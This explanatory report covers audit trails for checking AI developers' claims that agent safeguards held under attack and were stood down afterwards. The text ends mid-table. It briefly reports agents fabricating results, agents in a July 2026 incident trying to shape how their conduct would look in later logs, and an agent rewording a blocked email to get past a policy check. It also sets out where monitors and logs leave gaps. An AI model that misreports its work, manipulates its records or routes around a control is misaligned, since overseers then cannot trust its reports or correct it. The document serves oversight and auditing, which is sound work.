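# Audit logs for AI safeguards: the records outsiders need to check that controls held under attack and stood down afterwards

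## Why a developer's own account of its safeguards needs checking

Companies that develop advanced AI systems place safeguards around them and sometimes publish accounts of how those safeguards performed. An audit log is a record, made while the systems run, that someone outside the company can use to check such an account. The practice is much older than AI. Commercial aircraft carry flight recorders, and security teams keep event logs so that they can reconstruct a break-in. AI adds a complication because the system being monitored takes actions of its own and may also write the record.

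### Agents and the controls around them

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that can act as well as answer. The model picks a step, calls a tool to carry it out (such as running code, opening a file or sending a message), reads the result and picks the next step, until it finishes the task or something stops it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a firm's document agent that summarises a folder of papers and emails documents to people outside the firm, without an employee typing the emails. Larger tasks can take hundreds of steps, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) begins its guidance on auditability with the difficulty of reconstructing such long chains of actions afterwards.

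The companies that build agents run them in far greater numbers. AI developers alternate between training and testing. In a training run, the agents attempt many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. In a test, the developer measures what the model can do without changing it. Both usually happen in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be closed to the company's other systems and to the internet. Testers sometimes deliberately loosen the safeguards inside the sandbox, which makes the safeguards around it more important. OpenAI loosened them in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Shivam writes in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that the company wanted to measure the models' underlying capabilities.

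The control system is the full set of safeguards a developer places around its agents. Isolation keeps the agents in the sandbox. Permissions determine which files, tools and accounts each agent can reach. Monitors, some of which are AI models, check what the agents do and raise alarms. Approval gates block certain actions until a person or a program the developer trusts approves them. In Zhao's example, the firm promises that a person approves every external email. The system also needs a way to stop the agents, such as ending a run, cancelling a password or switching off a group of machines.

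In July 2026, about 700 agents from an OpenAI test took part in a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. The public knows about the attack largely from OpenAI's own report and from the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a contractor of the research group Redwood Research carried out that investigation on terms that OpenAI set.

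### Logs and audit trails

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a system writes as they happen. One line might give the time, the name of an agent and the tool it called. A transcript is the record of a single agent's run, with its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and their results.

Engineers keep logs mostly for their own use, to find out why something broke. As a result, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), whether an event is logged depends on the code that handled it, entries may be free text, and nothing guarantees that the log is complete or that later changes to it will show. Such a log is adequate for finding faults but not for judging the developer, because a missing entry may mean either that nothing happened or that nobody recorded it.

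*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that ties technical events to approvals, waivers and the people responsible for them. Another party can use it to reconstruct and check both what happened and who decided it, whereas ordinary logs tend to leave out the decisions. The paper gives the example of an imaginary bank whose chatbot has steered a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's reviewers want to know which version of the model was answering that day, with which settings, who had approved it, whether anyone had applied an emergency fix, and on whose authority. In many organisations this information exists but is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Even if each record is accurate, an outsider cannot trace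 the chatbot's answer to the person who let that version go live unless the records are linked.

The timing of a record also matters. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) surveys compliance guidance and reports that it emphasizes creating each record at the time of the event rather than reconstructing it afterwards. Even a careful and honest timeline that staff assemble in the week after an incident is an interpretation, so whoever checks it needs the entries made before anyone knew the outcome.

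The proposal to use audit trails for checking claims about AI goes back at least to Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They recommended ten mechanisms to help AI developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence could show to be more or less likely. One mechanism was the audit trail, "a traceable log of steps in system operation". They judged it immature in AI, pointed to the flight recorder as a precedent, and asked standards bodies to write requirements for safety-critical uses. Six years later, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* described research on auditing as comparatively mature, but this referred mainly to techniques for protecting entries against alteration. Recording the right events is a separate problem, and the scattered files that Ojewale and colleagues describe suggest that many organisations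 have yet to solve it.

### What counts as a check

A self-report is a developer's account of its own systems and conduct, such as an incident report, a blog post or the safety document that accompanies a new model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for the ways of going beyond self-reports.

- An *evaluation* is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them.
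- A *verification* confirms whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true.
- An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, in order to give assurance that what it has stated is accurate, that it meets the applicable standards, or both.

They use "assessment" as the general term for all of these, and they grade audits by how much confidence the findings deserve. They hold that an audit of a frontier company, one with the most capable systems, needs deep and secure access to non-public information.

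Suppose a developer states publicly that its safeguards held from 1 to 14 June. That is a self-report. In September the developer hires a team to attack the same safeguards and count how many attempts get through, which is an evaluation. Even an excellent evaluation may reveal little about June, since the settings may have changed and the team may have tried different attacks from the earlier ones. Finding out whether the statement is true requires verification, which means comparing it with the records from June. An auditor would also check whether those records can be trusted, whether the company followed its own incident procedure, and whether the people who signed off had the authority to do so.

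Outsiders can check a claim about what a model can do by repeating the test, but they can't repeat those two weeks in June to check how the safeguards performed. If the records are missing or unfit for that purpose, even a skilled outside team can't verify the developer's account.

### "Held" and "stood down"

After an attack, a developer will usually want to assure the public that its safeguards worked and that the emergency is over.

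When a developer claims that its safeguards *held*, it means that during a stated period, the attack window, the control system either blocked each attempt or detected and stopped it within a stated time. The attempts may come from outsiders or from the agents themselves. Allowing for detection is reasonable, since few people would call a control system a failure because an agent got past one barrier and a monitor ended the run ninety seconds later. But without a time limit, a developer could also claim that its safeguards held when it took nine days to notice an intrusion.

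A developer that says it has *stood down* is making three claims. The first is that the offending activity has ended. The second is that the developer has withdrawn its temporary exceptions, such as an administrator password given to an engineer for the emergency, or permission to change the software without the usual review. The third is that someone with the authority to decide has either lifted or renewed the emergency measures, which are the special restrictions and powers a developer brings in to deal with an attack. Examples include cutting a network connection, halting new training runs, and authorizing a small team to read every transcript and kill any run without asking permission.

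Ending or extending an emergency halt requires a decision, even if the agents have stopped and the spare passwords no longer work. A halt that nobody got round to lifting does no obvious harm by itself and may err on the side of caution, but emergency measures also tend to give some staff extra powers. A control system is largely a set of rules about who may do what, and those rules bind staff as well as agents. If a small team keeps powers it was given for a week, and nobody has decided that it should, then nobody with the authority to choose the rules has chosen the ones now in force. The control system has then failed, even if no agent is misbehaving. People who have to get work done under a halt that no one is responsible for will also start asking each other for favours, and each favour is a new exception that no one has written down.

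Emergency measures can run for months if someone with the authority to do so keeps renewing them. But an outsider cannot tell from the settings alone whether the company's leadership renewed a halt last Tuesday or everybody has forgotten it. The developer therefore has to record each decision to renew. Such records would fit the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, in which organisations enter approvals and waivers, with their reasons and scope, alongside the technical events.

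### Why the developer's word is weak evidence

The most familiar problem is that a developer has a stake in how its safeguards are judged. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2020 that organisations developing AI have an incentive to report mainly or only good outcomes, because disclosing an incident hurts the organisation that does so, while everyone benefits from the lesson. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a conflict of interest in how the companies are structured. The same firm decides how fast to release a product and whether the precautions suffice, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. The stakes are now legal as well as commercial. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that in his view showed a loss of control.

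A developer's account of its safeguards can be biased even if nobody lies. Whoever writes an incident report has to choose when the attack window starts and ends, and whether a late detection counts as a detection, and a stake in the outcome influences each choice. That influence favours the developer, so its admission that an attack got through deserves more belief than its assurance that none did. Honest developers are also worse off, because outsiders can't tell their true assurances from false ones. This is one reason they might welcome a check. Brundage and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that favourable audit evidence could help to clear a company that had behaved responsibly.

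A less familiar problem is that the records behind a developer's report may themselves be unreliable. How much a record can prove depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Zhao points out that, by default, an agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action. Often the agent also records the approvals it received. If the firm with the document agent uses that log to answer a customer's question about its outgoing mail, it is repeating, in good faith, the agent's account of its own actions. The firm can check the log against another record if a different team runs the mail server and the server keeps its own list of what was sent.

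METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that these included fabricated results, which is good evidence that agents sometimes misreport their work. During the events of summer 2026, some of OpenAI's agents tried to influence how their conduct would look afterwards, but Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* reports that their efforts did not affect the final logs that human reviewers saw. This record is a reason to arrange for a second writer for the logs before the next case, but not to assume that existing logs are false.

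A developer condenses an enormous volume of transcripts, alerts and messages into a few dozen pages, and most outsiders see only those pages. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which rarely reveal the precise conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Sometimes developers publish no summary at all. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, complained that he could not be sure whether an incident was unprecedented, because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

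Publishing everything would be a poor remedy because transcripts can contain trade secrets, personal data and details that would help the next attacker. In both of their papers, Brundage and his co-authors therefore favour an independent auditor who sees the confidential material and publishes conclusions. In November 2026 OpenAI announced broadly similar agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro quotes its promise to give them access to source code, monitoring systems and the staff responsible for the work, according to what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual researchers and chooses which employees they may speak to, and that its terms with Apollo Research allow it to withhold information on grounds of security,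 intellectual property or technical infeasibility. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection rests on terms that the companies published. Even with these limits, the assessors will see much more than the public does.

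## Stating "the safeguards held" so that records can settle it

Even an assessor with access to every log can't check the claim "our safeguards held during the attack", because it doesn't give dates, identify the rules in force, or specify how late a detection can come before it counts as a failure. Two careful assessors could read the same logs and reach opposite verdicts. The developer has to specify all three before the logs are of much use.

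### Four things to fix before reading the records

In the method that Zhao proposes, a claim about an AI agent is auditable once it specifies four things:

- the policy, and the version of it that applied
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and the writer of each
- the decision rule, which determines what verdict follows from what the records show

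As worded, neither "our agent is safe" nor the document-agent firm's promise that a person approves every external email can be settled by records. Zhao's rewritten version of the promise covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in one calendar month. For each of these emails, version 3 of the firm's policy requires a signed-in person to have approved, beforehand, a permission naming the recipient and the exact attachment. Three logs, each with a different writer, are relevant: the agent's log, the log of the server that issues permissions, and the log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

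The order matters because anyone who has already seen the records can choose a rule that the records satisfy. If the logs show a breach that lasted fourteen minutes, for example, they could set the limit at fifteen. The policy version matters because companies change their policies during a crisis, so a transfer that broke the rules on Tuesday may have been allowed on Monday.

### What the method takes from auditing

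Most of this is ordinary practice among accountants. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of past accounts. In these engagements, a practitioner gathers evidence and gives a conclusion on a statement, usually one that somebody else has made. The IAASB, which writes the standard, requires the practitioner to determine before accepting the job whether the criteria are suitable and whether the necessary evidence is likely to be obtainable. Vague descriptions of expectations don't count as suitable criteria. If the client restricts the work so much that no conclusion would be possible, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it.

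Zhao applies this structure to agents. The policy and its version serve as the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence.

The method also borrows a distinction from ISA 315, the standard on how auditors assess the risk of errors in a company's accounts. Its Australian counterpart, issued by the AUASB, defines *occurrence* to mean that recorded transactions really happened, and *completeness* to mean that nothing that should be recorded is missing. The accountancy body ACCA teaches its students that auditors test the two in opposite directions. They test occurrence by picking entries from the sales ledger and tracing them back to invoices and customer orders, and completeness by starting with customer orders and looking for them in the ledger.

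Someone can go through a control log line by line, confirm every blocked attempt in it, and learn nothing about the attempts that were never logged. Financial auditors face the same problem if they always start from the ledger, because they will never find a sale that was left out of it.

Zhao leaves out some of what accountants do, including sampling and materiality, the judgement of which errors are large enough to matter. An accountant can approve accounts that contain small mistakes, but a single breach disproves a claim that safeguards held against *every* attempt.

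### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

The decision rule leads to one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met the policy.

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one authenticated action within the claim's scope broke the policy. "Authenticated" means that the auditor has established that the action is genuine.
- *Supported*: the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions conformed.
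- *Undecidable*: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

Zhao's email case, which is constructed for teaching, shows that refuting the claim takes less evidence than confirming it. One email went to a press address. The agent's log contained a confirmation from its own chat interface, but the permission server had no permission that covered the email. If the server's log is complete for the relevant time, this email alone contradicts the claim for the whole month. For another email, all three logs agreed on the recipient and the attachment, and the server had recorded a person's approval in advance. That added very little support for the monthly claim, because the auditor still had to match every other delivery.

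The imbalance arises because the claim covers every action. One counterexample refutes it, but good examples establish it only if there is also reason to believe that no actions are missing from the record. Zhao proves, under an explicit model, that a log written only by the agent and the team that runs it cannot provide that reason.

Proving that a safeguard failed is sometimes hard, though. When the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval nobody gave, the auditor needs a complete copy of the record in which the approval would have appeared. In Zhao's case, a storage migration had destroyed an hour of the permission server's log, and no surviving record showed a permission for an email the agent had sent. The permission might still have existed, so the auditor can't determine whether the email was a violation, and reporting it as one would be an error.

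This could reward bad record-keeping, since a developer that loses the log of a breach gets "undecidable" instead of "contradicted". Zhao says the auditor should therefore report a lost log as a finding separate from the verdict. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner who can't obtain sufficient evidence can't issue a clean report either, and must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law allows it. Readers should take "undecidable" to mean that the developer has not shown what it claimed.

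Computer scientists worked out a formal version of the third verdict well before AI agents. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an algorithm for checking hospitals' disclosures of patient data against American privacy law. Given an incomplete log, it treats each basic fact as true, false or unknown. It checks as much of the policy as the log permits and returns the part that has to wait for more information.

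One of their examples is a rule that a hospital must answer a patient's request for her own records as soon as is feasible, and within 30 days. If the log for day 12 shows no answer, the hospital hasn't yet missed the 30-day deadline. If there is still no answer on day 31 and the log is complete, it has. A person has to judge whether an earlier answer was "feasible". Such questions are common. Garg and colleagues estimated that software could settle every basic question in only 17 of the privacy rule's 84 clauses on transmitting data, and at least 80% of the basic questions in another 24.

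Zhao has not tested the method on agents. The chapter describes a test that would involve planting known violations, deleting fields or whole records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict, including a correct "undecidable". Until someone runs such a test, the case for the method rests on its logic and on how well the same approach has worked for accountants.

### "Held" as a rule about attempts

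An email either had a valid permission or it didn't, whereas "held" also covers attempts that the control system stopped in time. For an attack window *W* and a time limit *T*, the rule is:

> The safeguards held if, for every attempt *a* in *W*: blocked(*a*), or [detected(*a*) and stop(*a*) − start(*a*) ≤ *T*].

Here start(*a*) is the moment the attempt began and stop(*a*) is the moment the control system ended it. The limit has to run from the start of the attempt rather than from detection, because otherwise the time an intruder spent unnoticed wouldn't count. The right length for *T* depends on how much damage an intruder could do in that time, and ten minutes is long enough to copy a great many files.

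The rule can't be more precise than the log. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents*, whose framework Zhao's method extends, that if none of the relevant entries contain a field the rule needs, nobody can tell from the log whether the rule was met, however many events it contains. If a control log had no stop times, nobody could use it to determine whether the safeguards held against attempts that got past the first barrier.

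When a developer reports an attack and mentions no breach, any of four things may have happened:

- *Nobody made an attempt.* The rule counts this as "held", because there is no attempt that fails the test. But the safeguards went untested, so the developer should publish the number of attempts next to the verdict.
- *The control system blocked the attempt.* This is what most readers will assume.
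- *The attempt succeeded, and the control system stopped it within the limit.* This also counts as "held", but data may have left in the meantime, and the developer should report these cases separately, with their times.
- *The outcome is unknown.* One such attempt is enough to rule out "supported".

An attempt that got through and was still running when the limit expired contradicts the claim.

A period without attempts can look the same in the log as a failure to record them. Nian and colleagues face the same problem with the phases of an agent's work. They suggest explicitly logging when each phase begins and ends, but consider the problem open. They also give an example of why logs should include blocked attempts. An agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only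 the sent email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was working normally or getting around the policy.

The decision rule also has to define what counts as one attempt. If an attacker tries a hundred variations in a minute, that could be counted as one attempt or a hundred. The choice does not affect whether the safeguards held, since the control system has to deal with every variation, but it greatly changes any success rate the developer quotes.

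A developer can settle all this before a scheduled test. Before a real attack, it can still file the policy, the time limit, the list of records and the definition of an attempt, but it can't know the dates. By the time it wants to make a claim about the attack, its staff have probably spent days reading the logs to fight it, and if they pick the dates by hand, they can leave out a first night when the safeguards did badly. The developer can instead file in advance a rule for choosing the dates. For example, the window might open at the attacker's earliest trace in any of the named records and close when the last trace ends. The records also have to run at least *T* past the end of the window, because an attempt that starts just before the window closes may not have an outcome until after it.

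### A constructed example: 200 attempts in March

In this invented example, a developer runs its agents on a research cluster, a group of linked machines. Its network policy, N-4, forbids sending data from the cluster to outside addresses without approval. From 1 to 3 March, testers try 200 times to send data out without approval, and they list the time and destination of each attempt. The time limit *T* is 10 minutes. The control log shows 197 attempts, all unsuccessful, and each matches an attempt on the testers' list.

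The records cannot settle whether the safeguards held against the testers' attempts. No record shows data arriving outside the cluster, but three attempts have no recorded outcome. The control log would look the same whether a tester's program crashed before sending anything, another barrier cut the connection before it reached the part of the system that writes the log, the log lost the entries, or the data got out without the control system detecting it.

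An auditor working only from the control log would have found 197 satisfactory entries and no sign of trouble. The gap appears only when the auditor starts from the testers' list, as accountants do to test for completeness. This makes the example easier to audit than a real attack, because real attackers don't hand over a list of what they tried. The finding should name the three attempts and the record that could settle what happened in them, such as the log of a network gateway run by another team.

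### How much a clean result would prove

If the auditor obtains the missing outcomes, matches all 200 attempts, and finds that no data got out, the claim is supported. The auditor can also use the result to estimate statistically how good the safeguards are, within limits.

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 fail is then (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.49%. If the true breach rate were any higher, a clean run of 200 would have had less than a 5% chance, so 1.49% is called the 95% upper bound. For *n* attempts without a breach, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, here 3/200 or 1.5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, not from the three missing entries.

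An attacker who made another 200 attempts against safeguards with a breach rate of only 1.5% would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

If the three attempts with missing entries had all got through, the upper bound would have been about 3.8%. Calculating from the other 197 alone gives roughly 1.5% again, but this assumes that the missing attempts were like the rest, and an attempt that beat the control system is more likely than most to have left no entry.

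Attackers who adapt violate both assumptions behind the bound. They learn from each blocked attempt, abandon what fails and focus on what nearly worked, so the chance of success changes as they go and each attempt depends on earlier ones. Once they find a way through, they can reuse it.

Attackers may also try methods that the testers never considered. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes an attacker who "steps outside" the defender's model and causes the bad outcome even though the system meets every security goal its designers set. Two hundred failed attempts with familiar methods therefore put no upper limit on how often an unfamiliar method would succeed.

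Even without a clever opponent, the 200 attempts may not be 200 independent trials. If the testers used ten methods twenty times each, and each method either always works or never does, they have effectively run ten trials, and the upper bound rises to about 26%. A developer that publishes such a bound should therefore also publish how many distinct methods the testers used and whether they could change their approach after each failure.

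Herley argues more broadly that people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because a system with no known flaws may have flaws that nobody has found yet. Part of the difficulty is that security claims usually extend into an open future. The claim about March avoids this by covering only three days that are already over. But as Herley anticipates, removing the future from a definition of security seems to defeat its purpose. Most people who ask whether the safeguards held in March want to know whether to trust them in April, and the March verdict is only evidence about that.

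### When the developer narrows the claim

A developer can abuse this precision by narrowing the claim until the records support it. In the March example, the developer could restrict the claim to "attempts that the control system logged". This would exclude the three attempts that the system did not log, and the verdict would change from undecidable to supported without any new evidence.

Accountants have rules against this. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner may not agree to change the terms of an engagement without reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. Criteria devised for one engagement are unsuitable if the resulting report misleads its readers. The IAASB allows an engagement to cover one part of a larger subject, but suggests considering whether the client is leaving out more significant parts with worse results.

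A lack of evidence is also not an acceptable reason to move from *reasonable* assurance to *limited* assurance. In a limited engagement, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything that suggests the statement is materially wrong. An outsider who had read only the control log could truthfully write that they had found nothing of this kind about the March test, and many readers would conclude that the safeguards had held.

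These rules bind only those who work under the standard. For everyone else, the simplest protection is to publish the broad statement and the narrowed claim side by side. Zhao's worksheet does this by putting the claim "as stated" on the top line, above the version that the auditor will check. For the document agent, the comparison reveals that the narrowed claim leaves out emails without attachments and accepts one approval for a whole batch of documents. For the March test, it would look like this:

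| | Broad statement | Narrowed claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Our safeguards held." | The control system blocked each of the testers' attempts to send data out of the research cluster, or detected and stopped it within 10 minutes. |
| Policy | None named | N-4, as in force from 1 to 3 March |
| Attempts and period | No limits given | The testers' 200 attempts, 1–3 March |
| Records and writers | None named | List of attempts (the testers); control log (the developer's control system) |
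| Verdict | Not checkable | Undecidable: no outcome for three attempts |
| Not covered | Not stated | Other attackers, other systems, the agents' own attempts, anything after 3 March |

The last row follows a suggestion in *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) that decision records in general should state what a decision does *not* establish. People tend to read too much into official words, taking "accepted" to mean "true" and "released" to mean "cleared for any use", and they can just as easily do the same with "held".

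Filling in a form guarantees little by itself. In tests on made-up records, Brandes found that a standard format check accepted a record with an empty claim, rule, scope and limits, and that a false record could pass every automatic check. A person still has to read the two columns and judge whether the gap between them is reasonable. In the March example, they might first ask why the claim covers only the testers.

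## What has to be recorded before and during an attack

Before an attack begins, a developer has to decide what to record. Nian and colleagues distinguish three times when it can work to make an agent auditable. Before deployment, it can inspect the code for places where records will be missing. During a run, it can check and record actions as they happen. Afterwards, it can only reconstruct events from whatever survives, and it cannot recover a field that nobody recorded.

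The developer also has to choose who writes each record. An outsider checking whether safeguards held would need roughly these:

| Record | What it should contain | Who should write it |
|---|---|---|
| *Before the attack* | | |
| Configuration | Model version, instructions, tool definitions | The system that deploys the agents |
| Permissions | The files, tools and accounts each agent may reach | The permission server |
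| Policy | The text, its version and the date it took effect | The team that owns the policy |
| Waivers | Which safeguards were off, where, until when, and who approved it | The approval system |
| *During the attack* | | |
| Actions | Each tool call, with the arguments that determine its effect | The agent's software, plus a component the agent can't alter |
| Gate decisions | Allowed, blocked or sent to a person, and under which rule | The gate |
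| Verdicts and alerts | What the monitor concluded about each action | The monitor |
| Monitor status | When the monitor was running and when it was down | The monitor, plus a separate system that watches it |
| Human responses | Who saw which alert, when, and what they did | The alerting system |
| Effects | What arrived, when and from which account | The receiving end, such as a mail or network gateway |

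If these records come from separate sources, an auditor can look for disagreements between them. Ten records from the agent's own software would be little better as evidence than one.

### The rules and settings in force

A model behaves differently with different instructions or tools, so an auditor can't tell from its name alone what was running. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording the settings that materially affect behaviour, including prompt templates, tool configuration and safety layers, but not "every low-level knob". They also want a record of who could change the deployed system or return it to an earlier version.

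Developers can easily leave the control system out of their records. Zhao notes that a draft documentation template from NIST, the US standards institute, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work. The template therefore has no defined field for an approval gate or the policy the gate applies, so a developer could fill in every field without saying which safeguards were on.

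Settings only show what could have happened. In Zhao's email case, the settings let the document agent write to any address, although its task involved a single outside lawyer. That is a good reason to tighten them, but it doesn't show whether the agent ever wrote to anyone else.

When a developer loosens safeguards for a test, as OpenAI did for ExploitGym, an attack meets fewer barriers than the developer's general description of its controls would suggest. Unless the developer recorded who approved each exception and how long it was to last, an auditor can't tell a planned exception from a fault or an unauthorised change.

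### Tying decisions to technical events

In the audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose, software writes the technical events automatically, for example when a deployment finishes or a setting changes. People write the decisions, which come in three types:

- An *approval* authorises something, such as using a dataset, deploying a model version or extending a release to more users.
- A *risk waiver* permits a departure from a standard control, within limits of time or scope.
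- An *attestation* is a signed-off statement, for instance that an evaluation is complete.

The record of each decision lists who made it, their reasons, any conditions and the supporting documents. Decision records and technical events have the same identifiers for the model, dataset or deployment involved, so an auditor can filter the log by one deployment and read the changes and the decisions about them in chronological order.

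This also lets software check some rules about authority. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of a rule that no high-risk system may finish deployment without an approval that covers it. A developer could write a similar rule for tests that nobody may switch off a safeguard without a waiver already in force. If an engineer switched off a filter at 9:00 and a manager signed the waiver at 11:00, each record might look fine by itself, but software could detect the violation from their order.

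They built a small open-source version in which compliance staff enter decisions through a simple command-line tool without touching the application's code. This version shows that the idea is practical to program. They leave to future research how developers and auditors would use such a trail and whether it would change anyone's behaviour. They also caution that the trail shows the order of events but not their causes.

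Another limitation matters more during an attack. Nian and colleagues point out that these event types cover a model's training, release and monitoring, but not the separate steps of an agent's run, such as tool calls, retries and handoffs between agents. A developer therefore has to extend the scheme to record these steps too.

### Actions, decisions and effects

A log can mention every action but omit the details that would make it useful. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that queries a database, where the log notes the query but not what the agent asked for or what came back. They measure missing actions and missing details separately. *Action coverage* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and *record fidelity* is the share of required fields that the log keeps for each recorded action. The database log has high coverage but low fidelity.

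The most important fields are the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email or the destination of a file. If the log records only that the agent called the send tool, a reviewer can't distinguish a routine report to a colleague from a leak of the same file to a stranger.

The gate should record what it allowed as well as what it blocked. If it refers an action to a person, the log should show the referral as a separate step, with the person's answer. The monitor needs its own record because it may raise an alarm about a sequence of actions that the gate's rules allowed one by one.

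Human responses are often the hardest part to reconstruct, because much of the work happens in calls and chat messages. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording when someone noticed the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they consulted, what they decided and what follow-up they promised. Some of these records are indispensable because a claim that safeguards held includes a time limit. If an agent got past the gate and an engineer ended its run, the verdict depends on the minute the engineer ended it.

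A record from the receiving end shows whether the action had any effect. A send tool can report success for a message that later bounced, or an error for one that went through. In Zhao's case, the mail gateway computes its own fingerprint of each attachment, a short code that changes if the file does. For the email where all three of the firm's logs matched, the permission server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later.

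When several agents work together, the log should also show who asked for the action. If agent A gives a task to agent B, and B calls an outside service, a log of B's call alone leaves out A. Recording this is still difficult in practice. Aegis, a tool that some of Nian's co-authors built to check agents' actions before they happen, records the agent that made the call but only part of the chain of requests behind it.

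### When nothing happened

If a monitor log contains no alerts, the monitor may have run all night and found nothing, or it may have crashed at midnight.

The monitor can write a status entry at a fixed interval, say once a minute, with the number of actions it checked and the number of alerts it raised. An entry of "412 actions checked, no alerts" is evidence that the monitor was running during that minute, and that the lack of alerts was not due to an outage. The count is useful because a running monitor may not receive every action. If the gate handled 412 actions in a minute and the monitor checked 90, then 322 actions went unmonitored.

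A crashed monitor can't record its own outage, so a separate system has to detect when the status entries stop and log the start and end of the gap. Ojewale and colleagues' scheme supports this because an organisation can require a check at a stated frequency. A missed check then appears as a violation of that rule.

During a monitor outage, the developer cannot count the absence of alerts as evidence that the safeguards held. They may still have held if the gate blocked every attempt, which its log would show.

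### Shared identifiers and clocks

An auditor with six logs has to work out which entries record the same action. The simplest solution is a correlation identifier, a code that every component copies into its entry for that action. Without one, the auditor has to match entries by recipient, file and time. That can work for a handful of emails, but it fails when an attacker sends the same file to the same address a hundred times in a minute.

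Preferably, a component the agent doesn't control should assign the code. Participants that write separate records can still cooperate to link them. A draft audit architecture at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has each participant generate its own records and aims to link what the user wanted, which agent received the task, what it had permission to do and what it did.

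Every action also needs a timestamp, which some records of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lacked. The timestamps are only comparable if the machines synchronise their clocks. Suppose the network gateway records the start of an attempt, the control system records its end, and each clock may be wrong by up to 10 seconds. The two errors can add up to 20 seconds, so a measured time of 9 minutes 50 seconds could be anything from 9:30 to 10:10, and the auditor can't tell whether the control system met a ten-minute limit. A developer should therefore record how far each clock has drifted, as well as the time it shows.

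Some log formats require each timestamp to be no earlier than the one before it. That catches entries in the wrong order, but not a clock that is consistently an hour slow.

### Why a click is not an authorisation

In Zhao's email case, the agent's log showed a confirmation for tx-23, an email to a press address, but there was no permission for it on the server. The confirmation was under the account of a user called Alvarez. Someone at the firm might reasonably object that Alvarez clicked "yes", so a person did approve the email.

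But the agent's own interface wrote that entry. Zhao's proof uses two histories with identical records: one in which Alvarez approved the email, and another in which nobody did but the interface recorded a confirmation anyway. An auditor who has only those records can't tell which history happened, so the records can't support a claim that a person approved every email.

A permission from a separate server is better evidence because the agent can't write it. It is also more specific, since a permission to send one document to a lawyer can't be used to send another to a journalist. And because the permission exists before the email goes out, the mail gateway could refuse to deliver the email without it.

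The IETF is moving towards the same distinction. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) proposed ways to apply existing internet standards to agents' identities and permissions. An IETF working group adopted the proposal, and a draft known as AIMS has succeeded it. Zhao quotes the AIMS draft's position that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". They have to be tied to a permission from the server.

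None of this shows what Alvarez meant to do. The user may have wanted the email sent, though it would still have broken the policy. A server's record of approval doesn't show what the person understood either, since people can approve permissions carelessly. Zhao argues against asking for a click on every action, partly because constant requests may lead people to trust the machine by default. Outsiders can still check a single considered approval for a limited batch of documents.

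### One blocked attempt, entry by entry

In the March example, testers tried 200 times to send data out of a research cluster, against policy N-4. Suppose that the developer had kept all the records described so far. The 118th attempt might have left these entries:

| Time (UTC) | Writer | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 28 Feb, 16:20:00 | Deployment system | Configuration C-31 goes live: model version, instructions, tool definitions, permissions, policy N-4 |
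| 28 Feb, 17:05:00 | Approval system | Waiver W-6: content filter off for C-31 from 1 to 3 March; requested by the test lead, approved by the head of security |
| 2 Mar, 14:06:00 | Monitor | Running; 412 actions checked in the past minute; no alerts |
| 2 Mar, 14:06:58 | Testers | Attempt 118 starts: send a file to files.example.net |
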